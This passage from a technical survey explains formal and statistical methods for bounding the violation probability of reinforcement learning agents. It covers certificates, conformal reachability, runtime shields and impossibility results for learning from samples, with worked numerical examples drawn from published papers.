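The conditions are linear in the values of $V$, so if the list of states is short, a standard optimisation program can find the lowest valid $V(A)$. In a continuous space, $V$ is usually a neural network or a polynomial. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) divides the work between a learner and a verifier. The learner adjusts the network until the conditions hold at a sample of states. The verifier then searches the whole space for a state where they fail.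 If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the sample and adjusts the network again.

The proof is complete only when the verifier shows that no counterexample exists. Any function $V$ that passes the full check is a valid certificate, regardless of how the learner found it. But the loop may never end, and in some settings no learning procedure is guaranteed to find a certificate. Failure to find one is not evidence that the policy is dangerous.

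A verifier can't visit every point in a continuous space, but it can cover the space with a grid if nothing changes too abruptly between grid points. Suppose that moving the agent's state by a distance $d$ changes the expected one-step drop in $V$ by at most $Kd$. If every state lies within distance $\tau$ of a grid point, it is enough to check that

$$V(x) - \mathbb{E}[V(x')] \ge K\tau$$

at every grid point $x$, where $x'$ is the next state. Between grid points the drop can shrink by at most $K\tau$, so $V$ can't rise in expectation anywhere. Bound propagation over each grid cell can check the other conditions, such as $V \ge 1$ in unsafe states.

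The constant $K$ depends on how steep the dynamics, the policy and $V$ are. A steep $V$ requires either a larger drop or a finer grid. The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as a model checker's list of states does.

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with a suitable reward, a policy's own value function can supply the certificate $V$. If the agent earns a reward only at its goal and discounts later rewards, the expected value rises as the agent gets closer. Subtracting the value from its maximum gives a quantity that falls, as a certificate should. An engineer would only need to estimate the values of a fixed policy and check the result, instead of solving a large constrained optimisation problem.

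However, their theorems concern policies that meet the requirement with probability 1, so they don't give a bound such as 1%. The experiments used small grid worlds, where the value equations have an exact solution and the model checker PRISM could confirm the answers. In a larger space, the engineer would have to estimate the values from data, and those estimates might fail the check.

### From nine rooms to six dimensions

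In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) tried this kind of proof on a simulated agent that had to cross a floor of nine rooms without touching a wall. The agent's state was its position on a square 3 units wide. The agent could move up to 0.1 units in each direction per step, and random noise disturbed every move.

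Their certificate required $V$ to keep falling by a minimum amount on average until the agent reached the goal. Since $V$ can't fall below zero, this rules out wandering forever as well as hitting a wall. They started from a policy trained with PPO and adjusted it together with the certificate, so the proof applied to the adjusted policy.

They also proved a stronger bound than earlier work had. A certificate $V$ that starts at 1 and must reach $\lambda$ before a violation gives a bound of $1/\lambda$. If the agent can move only a limited distance per step and $V$ isn't too steep, $V$ takes at least $N$ steps to rise from 1 to $\lambda$. The expected value of $V$ shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ at every step, so the bound becomes $\gamma^N/\lambda$. In their example, with $\lambda = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this lowers the bound on failure from 1% to less than 0.14%.

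The direct attempt to certify the whole journey failed. The PPO policy sometimes hit a wall, and the search for a certificate ran out of time. The journey was then divided into shorter trips between rooms, with a limit of four hours for each. The certified chances of success for single trips ranged from 57.7% to 75.1%. The best complete route had three trips, certified at 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Multiplying these gives about 33%, so the method could prove only that the agent would fail at most 67% of the time.

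The 67% bound is very weak, and none of the runs shown from the certified policies touched a wall. Three test episodes without a failure would give an upper bound of 63% on the probability of failure, with 95% confidence. The certificate has no error allowance or time limit, and it holds wherever in the starting area the agent begins, but a 67% bound is still too weak to justify accepting a robot.

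Later methods prove much stronger bounds. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains controllers and certificates for systems that move continuously under random noise. It certified a 95% chance of reaching the goal safely in every case study, including a pendulum that must swing upright and a chaotic system with three variables. These tasks differ from Nine Rooms, so the numbers don't measure progress on a single problem. The paper reports that its method is still limited to five dimensions. A policy that reads a 64-by-64-pixel grey image has 4,096 inputs, and a certificate for it would also need a model of how the image changes as the agent moves.

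The main practical objection to certificates is therefore that they scale poorly. Marzari and colleagues call scalability the dominant bottleneck in verifying behaviour over many steps, and note that the field has no standard benchmarks for comparing such methods.

### When the dynamics are unknown

A more basic objection is that the expected value of $V$ depends on transition probabilities that the engineer may not know. If the engineer estimates them, the certificate proves a bound for the estimated model, which is subject to the same sampling errors as in model checking.

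One way to address this is to check the certificate against the ranges from an interval model. In the four-state chain, the certificate of 0.02 at A and 0.08 at B fails under the worst-case values from the data (7.6% for a fall from B and 21.8% for a move from A to B). Raising it to 0.021 at A and 0.096 at B makes both checks pass and gives the same 2.1% bound as solving the chain with those values. Because the ranges come from data, the certificate gives a PAC guarantee, even though the check itself is exact. *Neural Proofs* describes another method, by Rickard and colleagues, that replaces the verifier's exhaustive search with the samples used in training and also gives a PAC guarantee.

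#### Conformal reachability

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) assume no knowledge of the dynamics. They train a network to predict the next state, and they chain its predictions into a path for the whole episode. They then use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a range for future ones.

For example, an engineer can run the finished policy for 900 new episodes, give the prediction error at each step a suitable weight, record the largest weighted error in each episode, and take the 811th smallest of these values. If the next episode comes from the same distribution, its largest weighted error is equally likely to take any of the 901 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the 811th is at least $811/901$, or just over 90%. This holds for any dynamics and however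 bad the predictions are, although bad predictions produce wide ranges.

The ranges form a band around the predicted path. If the band contains no unsafe state, the episode is safe unless the real path leaves the band. Ma and colleagues check the bands for $N = 2{,}000$ new starting states and find the share $q$ that are safe. With $m$ as the chance that a path leaves its band, their theorem gives

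$$\Pr(\text{safe episode}) \ge \left(q - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-m)(1-\delta).$$

They set $m = 10\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$. Even if all 2,000 bands are safe, the result is only 82.9%, so these settings cannot prove a violation probability below 17%.

The theorem also requires a 90% chance of staying in the band from every starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees 90% only on average over starting states. Adding the probabilities of the two ways to fail avoids this problem. A violation requires either an unsafe band or a path that leaves its band, so its probability is at most $(1 - q + 0.03) + 0.10$. The best possible bound is then about 13%, with the 5% error allowance stated separately. This still treats the 10% as exact, although it is an average over possible calibration sets.

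Simple counting would give a much tighter bound from the same data. Ma and colleagues use 1,000 calibration episodes, including 100 used to choose the weights. If none of the 1,000 contained a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation probability would be 0.3%.

The bands are more useful during training, because they show where the agent comes close to danger or where the predictions are unreliable. Ma and colleagues reward the agent for keeping the bands narrow and clear of unsafe states. In CartPole, their policy kept a high certified probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while none of the five rival methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On two drone tasks, two of the rival methods matched it on certified safety, but only because their drones learned to stay almost still, which earned very little reward. One of the seven tasks had a 72-dimensional state,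 far larger than the certificates above can handle.

#### Safety with no time limit

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) addresses a narrower uncertainty. It assumes that the engineer knows the equations of motion and the full range of possible disturbances, such as gusts of wind, but not how likely each one is.

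The first step is a proof that an agent can have a positive chance of staying safe forever only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set of states that the agent never leaves, whatever disturbances occur. Without one, some sequence of disturbances would push the agent out of the safe region, and over unlimited time such a sequence is certain to happen. An engineer can compute an invariant set without knowing any probabilities.

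That leaves the risk on the way to the set. Wu and colleagues look for a function $h$ that is positive only inside the safe region and grows by at least a fixed factor at every step until the agent reaches the invariant set. Because $h$ has a maximum, the agent must arrive within some number of steps $K$ if the growth never fails. They require growth only for a sample of observed disturbances, and use the scenario approach to show that a new disturbance breaks the condition with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is a limit for one step, not for an episode. The chance of staying safe forever is then at least

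$$(1-\varepsilon)^K.$$

The exponent is the number of steps the agent takes to reach the invariant set. With $\varepsilon = 3\%$ and two such steps, the bound is 94%, however long the agent runs afterwards. An earlier method by some of the same researchers multiplies by 0.97 for every step of operation, so its bound falls below 5% after 100 steps.

The required number of disturbance samples is

$$M \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m + 1\right),$$

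where $m$ is now the number of coefficients in $h$. A full fourth-degree polynomial in two variables has 15 coefficients, so with $\varepsilon = 3\%$ and $\delta = 0.1\%$ the engineer needs 1,528 samples. Each sample is a single disturbance, not a whole episode.

In their first example, the invariant set fills only 10% of the safe region, and requiring the growth condition to hold for every possible disturbance certifies nothing beyond that set. The sampled version certifies about 87% of the region, although the guarantee is weaker for states further from the invariant set and falls to 63% for those that need 15 steps. In all nine test systems, the method certifies at least an 80% chance of permanent safety over a larger region than either worst-case method covers. For the largest system, which is six-dimensional, that region is 19% of the safe region, compared with 6.5% for the invariant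 set alone.

A safety probability of at least 80% still allows up to a 20% chance of a violation. To certify a violation risk of at most 1% for a state five steps from the invariant set, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.2%, which requires almost 23,000 samples for the same polynomial. Disturbance samples may be easy to generate, but each one adds a constraint to the optimisation problem, which can shrink the certified region.

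The assumptions also exclude many learned policies. The engineer must be able to measure the disturbances, and each must be independent of the last, but a gust of wind often lasts for several steps. The published procedure also requires the equations of motion, including the policy, to be polynomials, and a ReLU network is not a polynomial. An engineer could approximate the network with a polynomial, but the guarantee would then apply only to the approximation unless the engineer also accounted for the approximation error.

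## Enforcing the bound while the agent runs

A certificate has to account for everything the learned policy might do, which is hard when the policy is a large neural network. A shield avoids this difficulty by checking each action before the agent carries it out and replacing any whose risk is too high. The engineer bounds the risk of the policy and the shield together, using a proof that depends only on the shield and therefore holds whatever actions the network outputs.

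### How a shield works

The engineer starts with a model of the environment and removes everything that doesn't affect safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a streaming task with 44,440 possible observations, each combining a danger level, the time and the amount of data in a buffer. The buffer affects only the reward, so the shield needs just the danger level and the time, which have 2,222 combinations.

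A model checker then computes the lowest achievable future risk of each state, $V_{\min}(s)$. This is the violation probability if the agent behaves as safely as possible from that state on. The risk of an action is the average of this value over the states it may lead to:

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{\min}(s').$$

Suppose the agent in the four-state chain can take the short route or the detour at A, and can hurry or step carefully at B. The lowest future risk is 0 at A, where the agent can take the detour, and 1% at B, where it can step carefully and then take the detour. The short route therefore has a risk of $0.2 \times 1\% = 0.2\%$, a careful step 1% and a hurried step 9%.

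The last component is a rule for blocking actions. The shields that Alshiekh and colleagues introduced in 2018 exclude violations altogether, so they would block the short route. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the tolerance is zero, such a shield never interferes with a policy that is already safe. But it also blocks any action with even a one-in-a-billion risk, which in many environments leaves the agent with almost no allowed actions.

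In 2020, Jansen and colleagues proposed probabilistic shields, which compare each action with the safest one available. In the version that Heck and colleagues describe, the shield blocks an action if $V_{\min}(s)$ is less than a chosen fraction of $Q_{\min}(s,a)$. With a fraction of 0.1, the shield lets the agent hurry at B, because 1% is more than a tenth of 9%, but with a fraction of 0.2 it blocks hurrying. At A the lowest risk is zero, so any fraction above zero blocks the short route.

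### From a step to an episode

A threshold of this kind applies to one decision and assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. An agent that keeps taking permitted risks breaks this assumption at every step, and the risks accumulate. For example, an independent risk of 0.1% per step becomes a 63% risk over 1,000 steps.

There is an exact way to convert step risks into an episode risk. Each action adds the difference between its own risk and the lowest achievable one, and the violation probability is the starting value plus the expected sum of these additions:

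$$p_\pi = V_{\min}(s_0) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(Q_{\min}(s_t,a_t) - V_{\min}(s_t)\big)\right].$$

In the chain, an agent that always takes the short route and always hurries adds 0.2 percentage points to its violation probability at each visit to A and 8 points at each visit to B. It visits A 1.22 times and B 0.24 times per episode on average, so the total is 2.2%, which is 11 times the 0.2% that the shield calculated for the short route.

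If a shield limits the risk added at each step to $c$, the risk over an episode of $T$ steps is at most $V_{\min}(s_0) + cT$. An engineer who wants a 1% limit over 1,000 steps can set $c$ to 0.001%, provided the safest behaviour has no risk. However, this per-step limit can be stricter than necessary. It would stop a robot from taking a necessary 0.5% risk once per episode, even though the robot's total risk would be half the tolerance.

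### A budget for the whole episode

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead give the agent a violation budget, which starts at the tolerance. Before each action, the agent assigns a budget to every state that might come next. Each state's budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, an unsafe state's budget must be 1, and the expected next budget can't exceed the current one. The violation probability is then at most the starting budget, by the same argument as for a certificate.

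With a 1% budget at A, the agent may take the short route. It reaches B only one time in five and needs no budget at the goal, so it can assign 5% to B. At B it can then hurry half the time, since $0.5 \times 9\% + 0.5 \times 1\% = 5\%$. This uses up the budget, so if the agent returns to A it must take the detour. If it always steps carefully at B instead, it returns to A with a budget of about 4% and may take the short route again. The permitted actions therefore depend on the history as well as the present state.

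When the transition probabilities are known, such limits can be strict. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) set limits between 0.1% and 5% for tasks lasting 40 to 1,000 steps. The largest task had about 100,000 states.

Heck and colleagues prove that an ordinary shield can't both guarantee the risk limit and allow every safe policy. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into the left or right corridor, each of which has a safe exit and a fatal one, and the robot may take a fatal exit with a probability of at most 50%. A policy that takes the fatal exit in only one corridor is acceptable, but one that takes it in both always fails. When the robot heads for the fatal exit on the left, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the right, so the shield must either block an acceptable policy or let the unacceptable one through.

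This seems to contradict Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, who prove that their shield permits essentially every safe policy. But their agent, unlike one that outputs only actions, has to divide its budget before the coin lands. If it assigns 100% to the left corridor and 0% to the right, it has committed to taking the safe exit on the right. In their experiments, a fixed rule divides the spare budget equally among the next states, which is simpler but more restrictive than the theory requires.

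Heck and colleagues build shields for agents that output only actions. Their shield at first permits only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the agent's past choices and adds each one if the riskiest policy the shield would then permit still stays within the limit. The table compares this shield with two older designs on agents trained without regard to safety. Each cell gives the violation probability, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

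| Task and limit | No shield | Shield that excludes violations | Threshold per step | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% allowed | 47.9%, all allowed | 5.0%, 85% allowed |
| Small drone task, 5% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% allowed | 0.1%, 21% allowed | 5.0%, 26% allowed |
| Small drone task, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% allowed | 24.0%, all allowed | 20.0%, 66% allowed |
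| Large drone task, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% allowed | 13.9%, 92% allowed | 20.0%, 74% allowed |

The shield with a per-step threshold often acted either like no shield or like one that excludes violations. On the large drone task, it did better than the new shield on both measures, but only by luck, because its design does not guarantee the 20% limit.

A second version needs no log in advance and adds the agent's choices after each episode. It has to wait until then because, as Heck and colleagues show, adding choices partway through can permit an unsafe policy, even if every version of the shield is safe on its own. The slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second, so speed was not a serious obstacle.

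### Shields without a known model

The figures in the table assume that the engineer knows every transition probability. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drop that assumption by building the shield from an interval model, so that the budget holds even under the worst probabilities consistent with the data. They compared this shield with one that treats the estimated probabilities as exact, in six small environments and with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state.

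The shield with exact estimates often earned a high reward but frequently broke the safety limit with small or moderate numbers of samples. The interval shield stayed within the limit throughout. With few samples it was overcautious, and in one version of Pacman the ranges were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more samples, the interval shield's reward approached that of a shield with full knowledge.

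The measured safety is weak evidence because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. Even if none of them contains a violation, the probability of a violation per episode could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. The case for the shield therefore depends on its proof. The data requirement is also large. The streaming task needs 20,000 samples for each of two actions in 2,222 states, or almost 89 million simulated steps. It would need 1.8 billion if the buffer were kept in the model.

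Other methods replace the model with a critic, a network that learns to predict risk from experience. *ProSh* (2025) gives a guarantee that depends on its critic's accuracy, and its theory concentrates on deterministic environments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a multi-step manoeuvre will end safely. In navigation tasks, the resulting agent was considerably safer during training than one whose shield checked only one step ahead, and it performed the task equally well.

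A critic's prediction is a bound only if its error is also bounded, because small errors add up over an episode, as they do in a learned model.

In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020), the agent starts with limited knowledge of its own dynamics. The agent takes only actions it predicts to be safe, and widens that range as its predictions improve.

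### Carrying a proof over to a learned policy

Engineers who already have a proof about a hand-designed controller can reuse the proof. The proof usually covers a controller that permits several actions in each situation without specifying which is best. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) let a learning agent choose among the permitted actions, a method they call justified speculative control.

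Two monitors run alongside the agent. The controller monitor checks whether the verified controller could have chosen a proposed action. The model monitor checks whether the last movement agreed with the equations used in the proof. While the model monitor finds no discrepancy, the agent may take only actions that pass the controller monitor. If the model monitor finds one, the proof no longer applies and the agent may try anything. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe, during learning and afterwards, as long as the model is accurate and the agent observes the full state. The finished policy also needs a known safe action to fall back on.

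They tested this on a simulated car following another car. The verified rule always lets the car widen the gap, but lets it close the gap only if it could still avoid a collision after the next control cycle. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the finished policies from 12,848 starting positions. Ordinary Q-learning crashed from 10,492 of them, and the monitored agent crashed from none. When they added a 5% chance of a sudden shift in the car's position, which the model didn't include, the monitored agent crashed from five.

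The proof does not cover those five crashes, but it suggests a way to bound the risk. A violation can occur only in an episode where the model monitor finds a discrepancy, so the violation probability is at most the probability of such an episode. A tester can bound both by counting episodes with discrepancies as failures. The bound is useful only when discrepancies are rare, because with a 5% chance of one at each step, 92% of 50-step episodes would contain at least one.

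#### Verifying a plan before learning

In *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017) check a coarse plan before learning starts and then forbid actions that depart from it. In their example, a robot collects flags in a building where cameras watch some doorways, and it must have at least a 75% probability of reaching the exit without being captured. Treating each room as one location reduces the model from 14,976 states to 448. Of 10,000 random plans, 14 met both the 75% requirement and another on the number of flags collected.

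The robot then learned the details within a verified plan. With one of the plans, it reached the exit 78% of the time and earned an average reward of 4.5 after 100,000 training episodes. An ordinary agent reached the exit 72% of the time and earned an average of 4.0 after 20 million episodes.

However, the verified figure assumes that the robot learns to cross each doorway where the camera sees it least. Crossing in full view triples the chance of capture at each doorway, so a robot that always did this while following the same plan would reach the exit only about 45% of the time. Mason and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may break the requirement if it hasn't learned well enough. Using the full-view probabilities in the check would remove this assumption, but then even the safest of the three plans they tried would fail, because its chance of reaching the exit would drop from 90% to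 about 71%.

#### Shielding only where verification fails

Checking every action takes time. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the slowdown on five policies for a simple navigation task. None had collided in 100 test runs, but a verification tool found inputs on which each would choose an action leading to a collision. In a later comparison, the policies had collision rates of 0.2% to 0.6% without a shield and 0% with one. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, yet it made the computation 31 to 40 times slower.

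They reduce the slowdown by proving in advance that the policy is correct for some inputs and running the shield only on the others. A fast sampling method first divides the possible inputs into regions that look safe and regions that don't. A slower tool then tries to prove that the policy acts correctly throughout each region that looks safe. This took about two hours per policy, but only once. The shield was then active for 29% to 45% of the steps, and the slowdown fell to a factor of 13 to 22.

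On a second task, in which a robot navigated by local sensors, the shield was active in as few as 1.3% of the steps. Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal proofs for this task, so the result has only the statistical assurance that the sampling method provides.

### What a shield needs and what it costs

A shield can only use the state that the sensors report. If a camera fails to detect a person in front of the robot, the shield will let the robot drive on, even if the shield's proof is sound. Fulton and Platzer's model monitor can catch a sensor fault that makes the robot appear to move impossibly, but not one that hides an obstacle from the start.

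Testing the shielded agent in realistic conditions accounts for faults in both the model and the sensors. The policy and the shield together behave like one fixed policy with a memory, so the tester can count failures as before. The tester must freeze the shield first, because if it changes after each episode, each episode tests a different system.

Shields can also prevent the agent from doing its job. In a corridor task that Heck and colleagues tested, a shield that excludes violations allowed only 2% of the choices of an agent trained for reward alone. Their own shields allowed no more than that at a limit of 5%, but about 20% at a limit of 10% and over 90% at a limit of 20%. In Fulton and Platzer's experiment, the monitored car fell too far behind for 96% of the starting positions. The monitors can't fully explain this, because the ordinary agent kept a steady distance for only 72 starting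 positions, compared with 473 for the monitored one.

An agent trained without a shield may perform poorly when one is added. If its policy keeps proposing a blocked action, the agent may stand still for the rest of the episode, or the replacement action may take it into situations it never met in training. A shield that limits the risk of every policy still does so in these cases, but the agent may earn much less reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore train the agent with the shield active.

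That makes the shield a permanent part of the system. If it always blocks hurried steps at B, the agent never falls from hurrying there and never learns to avoid it, so the policy may be dangerous without the shield. Corsi and colleagues' method proves regions safe only for one particular network, so after any retraining the engineer has to verify them again before switching the shield off there.

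## What cannot be shown about an unknown environment

The methods described so far differ in how much an engineer must know about the environment beforehand. Counting failures requires only the ability to run episodes, whereas most certificates and shields require known transition probabilities. Many learned policies fall in between, because the engineer has sampling access, which means being able to try actions and see what follows without seeing the probabilities. Several theorems show that no algorithm can support certain claims from sampling access alone, because a transition that matters may be too rare to appear in the data.

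### How one tiny probability reverses the best policy

The theorems concern requirements written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing what should happen over an endless run. Its operators include "always" and "eventually". "Always upright" describes balancing a pole, and "eventually always upright" describes swinging up a pendulum and then holding it there.

A requirement is finitary if there is a fixed horizon by which every run has either met it or broken it. "Upright for 200 steps" is finitary, but "always upright" is not, because an agent that has stayed upright for a million steps can still fall. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that PAC learning is possible for finitary requirements and for no others. PAC learning means finding, with confidence $1-\delta$, a policy whose chance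 of meeting the requirement is within a chosen margin of the best achievable. The number of samples may depend on the margin, on $\delta$ and on the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

Suppose a robot must hang from a ledge forever and has two grips, one that never slips and one that slips with probability $q$ at every step. The robot never falls if it always uses the safe grip, but it is certain to fall eventually if it always uses the other, however small $q$ is. Swapping which grip slips therefore reverses the best policy, although it changes each transition probability by only $q$.

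If $q$ is one in a million, a learner that tries each grip 100,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing a slip, and can then only guess. Yang and colleagues show that in environments like this the number of samples must satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-q)},$$

where the 2 is there because a guess is right half the time. With $\delta = 5\%$ that is about 2.3 million samples. The learner doesn't know $q$, which could be smaller still, so no number fixed in advance is enough.

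*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) independently proves the result for safety requirements with no time limit. Applied to the ledge, the argument assumes that an algorithm is guaranteed, with 90% confidence, to output at most $N$ bad policies in total, where $N$ doesn't depend on $q$. If $q is small enough that the first $2N+1$ steps contain no slip with probability at least 90%, there is at least an 80% chance that the algorithm encounters no slip in those steps and that most of its first $2N+1$ policies favour the safe grip.

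If neither grip slips, however, the data look the same whichever grip is safe. On a ledge where neither grip slips, the algorithm would therefore have at least an 80% chance of mostly favouring A and at least an 80% chance of mostly favouring B. These chances add up to at least 160%, but they can't exceed 100% because the algorithm can't mostly favour both grips, so no such algorithm exists.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every non-finitary requirement by building a similar pair of environments for each. Their result holds even if the learner can sample from any state, so a better simulator doesn't help.

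### The same obstacle for a finished policy

Fixing the policy removes the choice between grips, but the problem remains. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) asked whether sampling access is enough to prove that a finished policy reaches a target with probability 1. For example, a robot has this property, called almost-sure reachability, if it always gets back to its charging station eventually. The certificate is a ranking supermartingale, whose expected value must keep falling by a minimum amount until the agent reaches the target, as in the nine-room experiment.

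Their counterexample has three states. In its simplest form, the agent moves from the first state to the second and then waits there, with a probability $q$ at each step of moving on to the target. If $q$ is above zero, the agent always arrives eventually. But until the last move appears in the data, the data look exactly as they would if the move were impossible and the agent waited forever. The chance of missing the move in $N$ attempts is $(1-q)^N$, and keeping it down to $\delta$ requires

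$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

With $q = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 29,956 samples. If $q$ is one in a million, it is almost three million, and the number grows without limit as $q$ shrinks. Akshay and colleagues conclude that no sample budget based only on $\delta$ and the number of states and actions is enough to learn a certificate, or to check one proposed by someone else.

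The argument has a gap, because a learner could guess a certificate without seeing the move. The values 2, 1 and 0 for the three states are valid for every $q$ above zero but invalid if $q$ is zero, so a checker still has to tell the two cases apart. This takes about 29,400 samples if the checker must be right 95% of the time in each case.

A small change to the example also rules out guessing. Suppose two states come before the target, the agent leaves each with probability $q$ per step, and the learner doesn't know which comes first. A valid certificate must give the earlier state the higher value, so no single guess is valid for both orders. The theorem's conclusion therefore still holds, because the learner needs at least about 23,000 samples for $q = 0.0001$, and this minimum again grows without limit as $q$ shrinks.

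Certificates that bound the violation probability with no time limit have the same problem. Suppose the agent finishes its task in a state where it waits forever, and the certificate gives this state the value 0.01. If the agent has an unseen probability $q$ at each step of falling from there into an unsafe state, whose value is 1, the expected next value is $0.01 + 0.99q$. This exceeds 0.01 for any $q$ above zero, so the certificate is invalid. The 1% bound is also false, because the agent is certain to fall eventually.

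### Why counting failures still works

None of this contradicts the bounds from counting failures. The rare-transition formula has the same form as the zero-failure formula, except that $q$, an unknown property of the environment, replaces $\varepsilon$, a tolerance that the tester chooses.

With a fixed horizon of $T$ steps, the tester doesn't need to know a move's probability $q$ at each step, because the move happens within the horizon with probability at most $qT$. A one-in-a-million slip adds at most 0.02 percentage points to the risk of a 200-step episode, although it makes an accident certain if there is no time limit. A move too rare to show up in a long test is also too rare to matter much within the horizon. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, give this as the general reason why the number of samples for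 finite-horizon objectives doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

Counting failures in test episodes can also be more informative than a proof of almost-sure reachability, which sampling can't provide. In the three-state example with $q = 0.0001$, the agent reaches the target with probability 1 but takes about 10,000 steps on average. If the agent is a robot whose battery lasts 1,000 steps and the target is its charger, it will fail to reach the charger in about 90% of episodes. A tester would discover this quickly, but a certificate of almost-sure reachability would not reveal it, because the certificate does not limit the number of steps.

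A certificate with a fixed horizon can also allow for rare moves, because it may let the expected value rise slightly at each step. If 60,000 samples from the waiting state contain no fall, then the probability of a fall, $q$, is at most about 0.005% with 95% confidence, and the unseen fall adds at most one percentage point to the risk over 200 steps.

A bound over a fixed horizon does not cover later steps. A fixed horizon also makes some different requirements equivalent. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, point out that on a finite run, "always eventually at the charger" and "eventually always at the charger" both mean only that the robot is there at the last step. On an endless run, the first requires the robot to keep returning to the charger, while the second requires it to eventually stay there.

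### What a known minimum probability buys

The impossibility proofs require $q$ to be arbitrarily small, which a known minimum transition probability, $p_{min}$, prevents. If $p_{min}$ is 0.0001, we can conclude with 95% confidence that a move that hasn't appeared in 29,956 attempts is impossible.

Akshay and colleagues use this to learn a certificate in three steps:

1. They estimate the transition probabilities from samples.
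2. They calculate each state's expected number of steps to the target in the estimated model. This number falls by exactly 1 per step on average, so it is a valid certificate for the model.
3. They check that the certificate also holds in the real environment. Let $\eta$ be the sum of all the errors in the estimated probabilities and $B$ the largest value of the certificate. The errors can change the expected next value by at most $B\eta$, so the certificate still falls on average if $B\eta < 1$.

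The role of $p_{min}$ is to limit $B$ in advance. If every state has a path to the target of at most $D$ moves, the expected time to reach it is at most $D/p_{min}^D$. The method allows for errors in the model by using $p_{min}/2$ instead, and aims for a total error of at most

$$\frac{(p_{min}/2)^D}{2D}.$$

With $p_{min} = 0.1$, this is about 0.0006 for a target two moves away, but $3 \times 10^{-8}$ for one five moves away. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the five-move case needs on the order of $10^{15}$ samples. The learner doesn't know $D$ either, and may have to assume it is one less than the number of states. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether this exponential growth is avoidable.

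They also tested how strict the condition $B\eta < 1$ is in seven small environments, four of which are shown in the table. The theory guarantees the certificate if $1 - B\eta$ is positive, and the certificate is in fact valid if the last column is positive.

| Environment | $B$ | $\eta$ | $1 - B\eta$ | Smallest average drop per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 5.0 | 0.010 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
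| Four-state cycle, moves at 10% | 20 | 0.020 | 0.600 | 0.933 |
| Four-state cycle, moves at 1% | 200 | 0.0167 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
| 100 states, one rare move | 10,667 | 0.010 | −105.667 | 0.958 |

The condition failed in three of the seven environments, but the certificate was valid in all of them. Akshay and colleagues describe the condition as sound but conservative, because a single rare move can make $B$ very large without invalidating the certificate elsewhere.

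However, each "true" environment was the model with slightly altered probabilities; no model was learned from samples. Whether the certificate stays valid depends on where the errors fall. Suppose an agent near its target has a 1% chance per step of reaching it and a 1% chance of slipping back to a farther state, from which it returns with a 2% chance per step. The expected times to reach the target are 150 steps from the nearer state and 200 from the farther one, the same values as in the slower cycle. If the true chance of reaching the target is 0.3%, the total error is only 0.014, but the expected value at the nearer state rises by 0.05 per step, so the certificate is invalid. A larger total error did no harm in the slower cycle because it was spread over three states instead of falling entirely on the most important move. An engineer can't assume that real errors will be as harmless.

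The guarantee also covers only almost-sure reachability. Akshay and colleagues leave to future work requirements that combine reaching a target with avoiding unsafe states, so their theorem doesn't limit the violation probability to a value such as 1%.

#### Knowing how quickly behaviour settles

Perez and colleagues suggest a different piece of prior knowledge, the recurrence time. This is the number of steps after which, in all but a small share $\kappa$ of episodes, the agent has entered a group of states that it never leaves and has visited each of them at least twice. An episode of that length shows what the agent will keep doing. A tester who knows the recurrence time can therefore count failures even for a requirement with no time limit, though this adds an error of up to $\kappa$.

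A known $p_{min}$ gives an upper limit on the recurrence time for an environment with $n$ states:

$$2n\,\frac{\ln(\kappa/2)}{\ln(1-p_{min}^{\,n})}.$$

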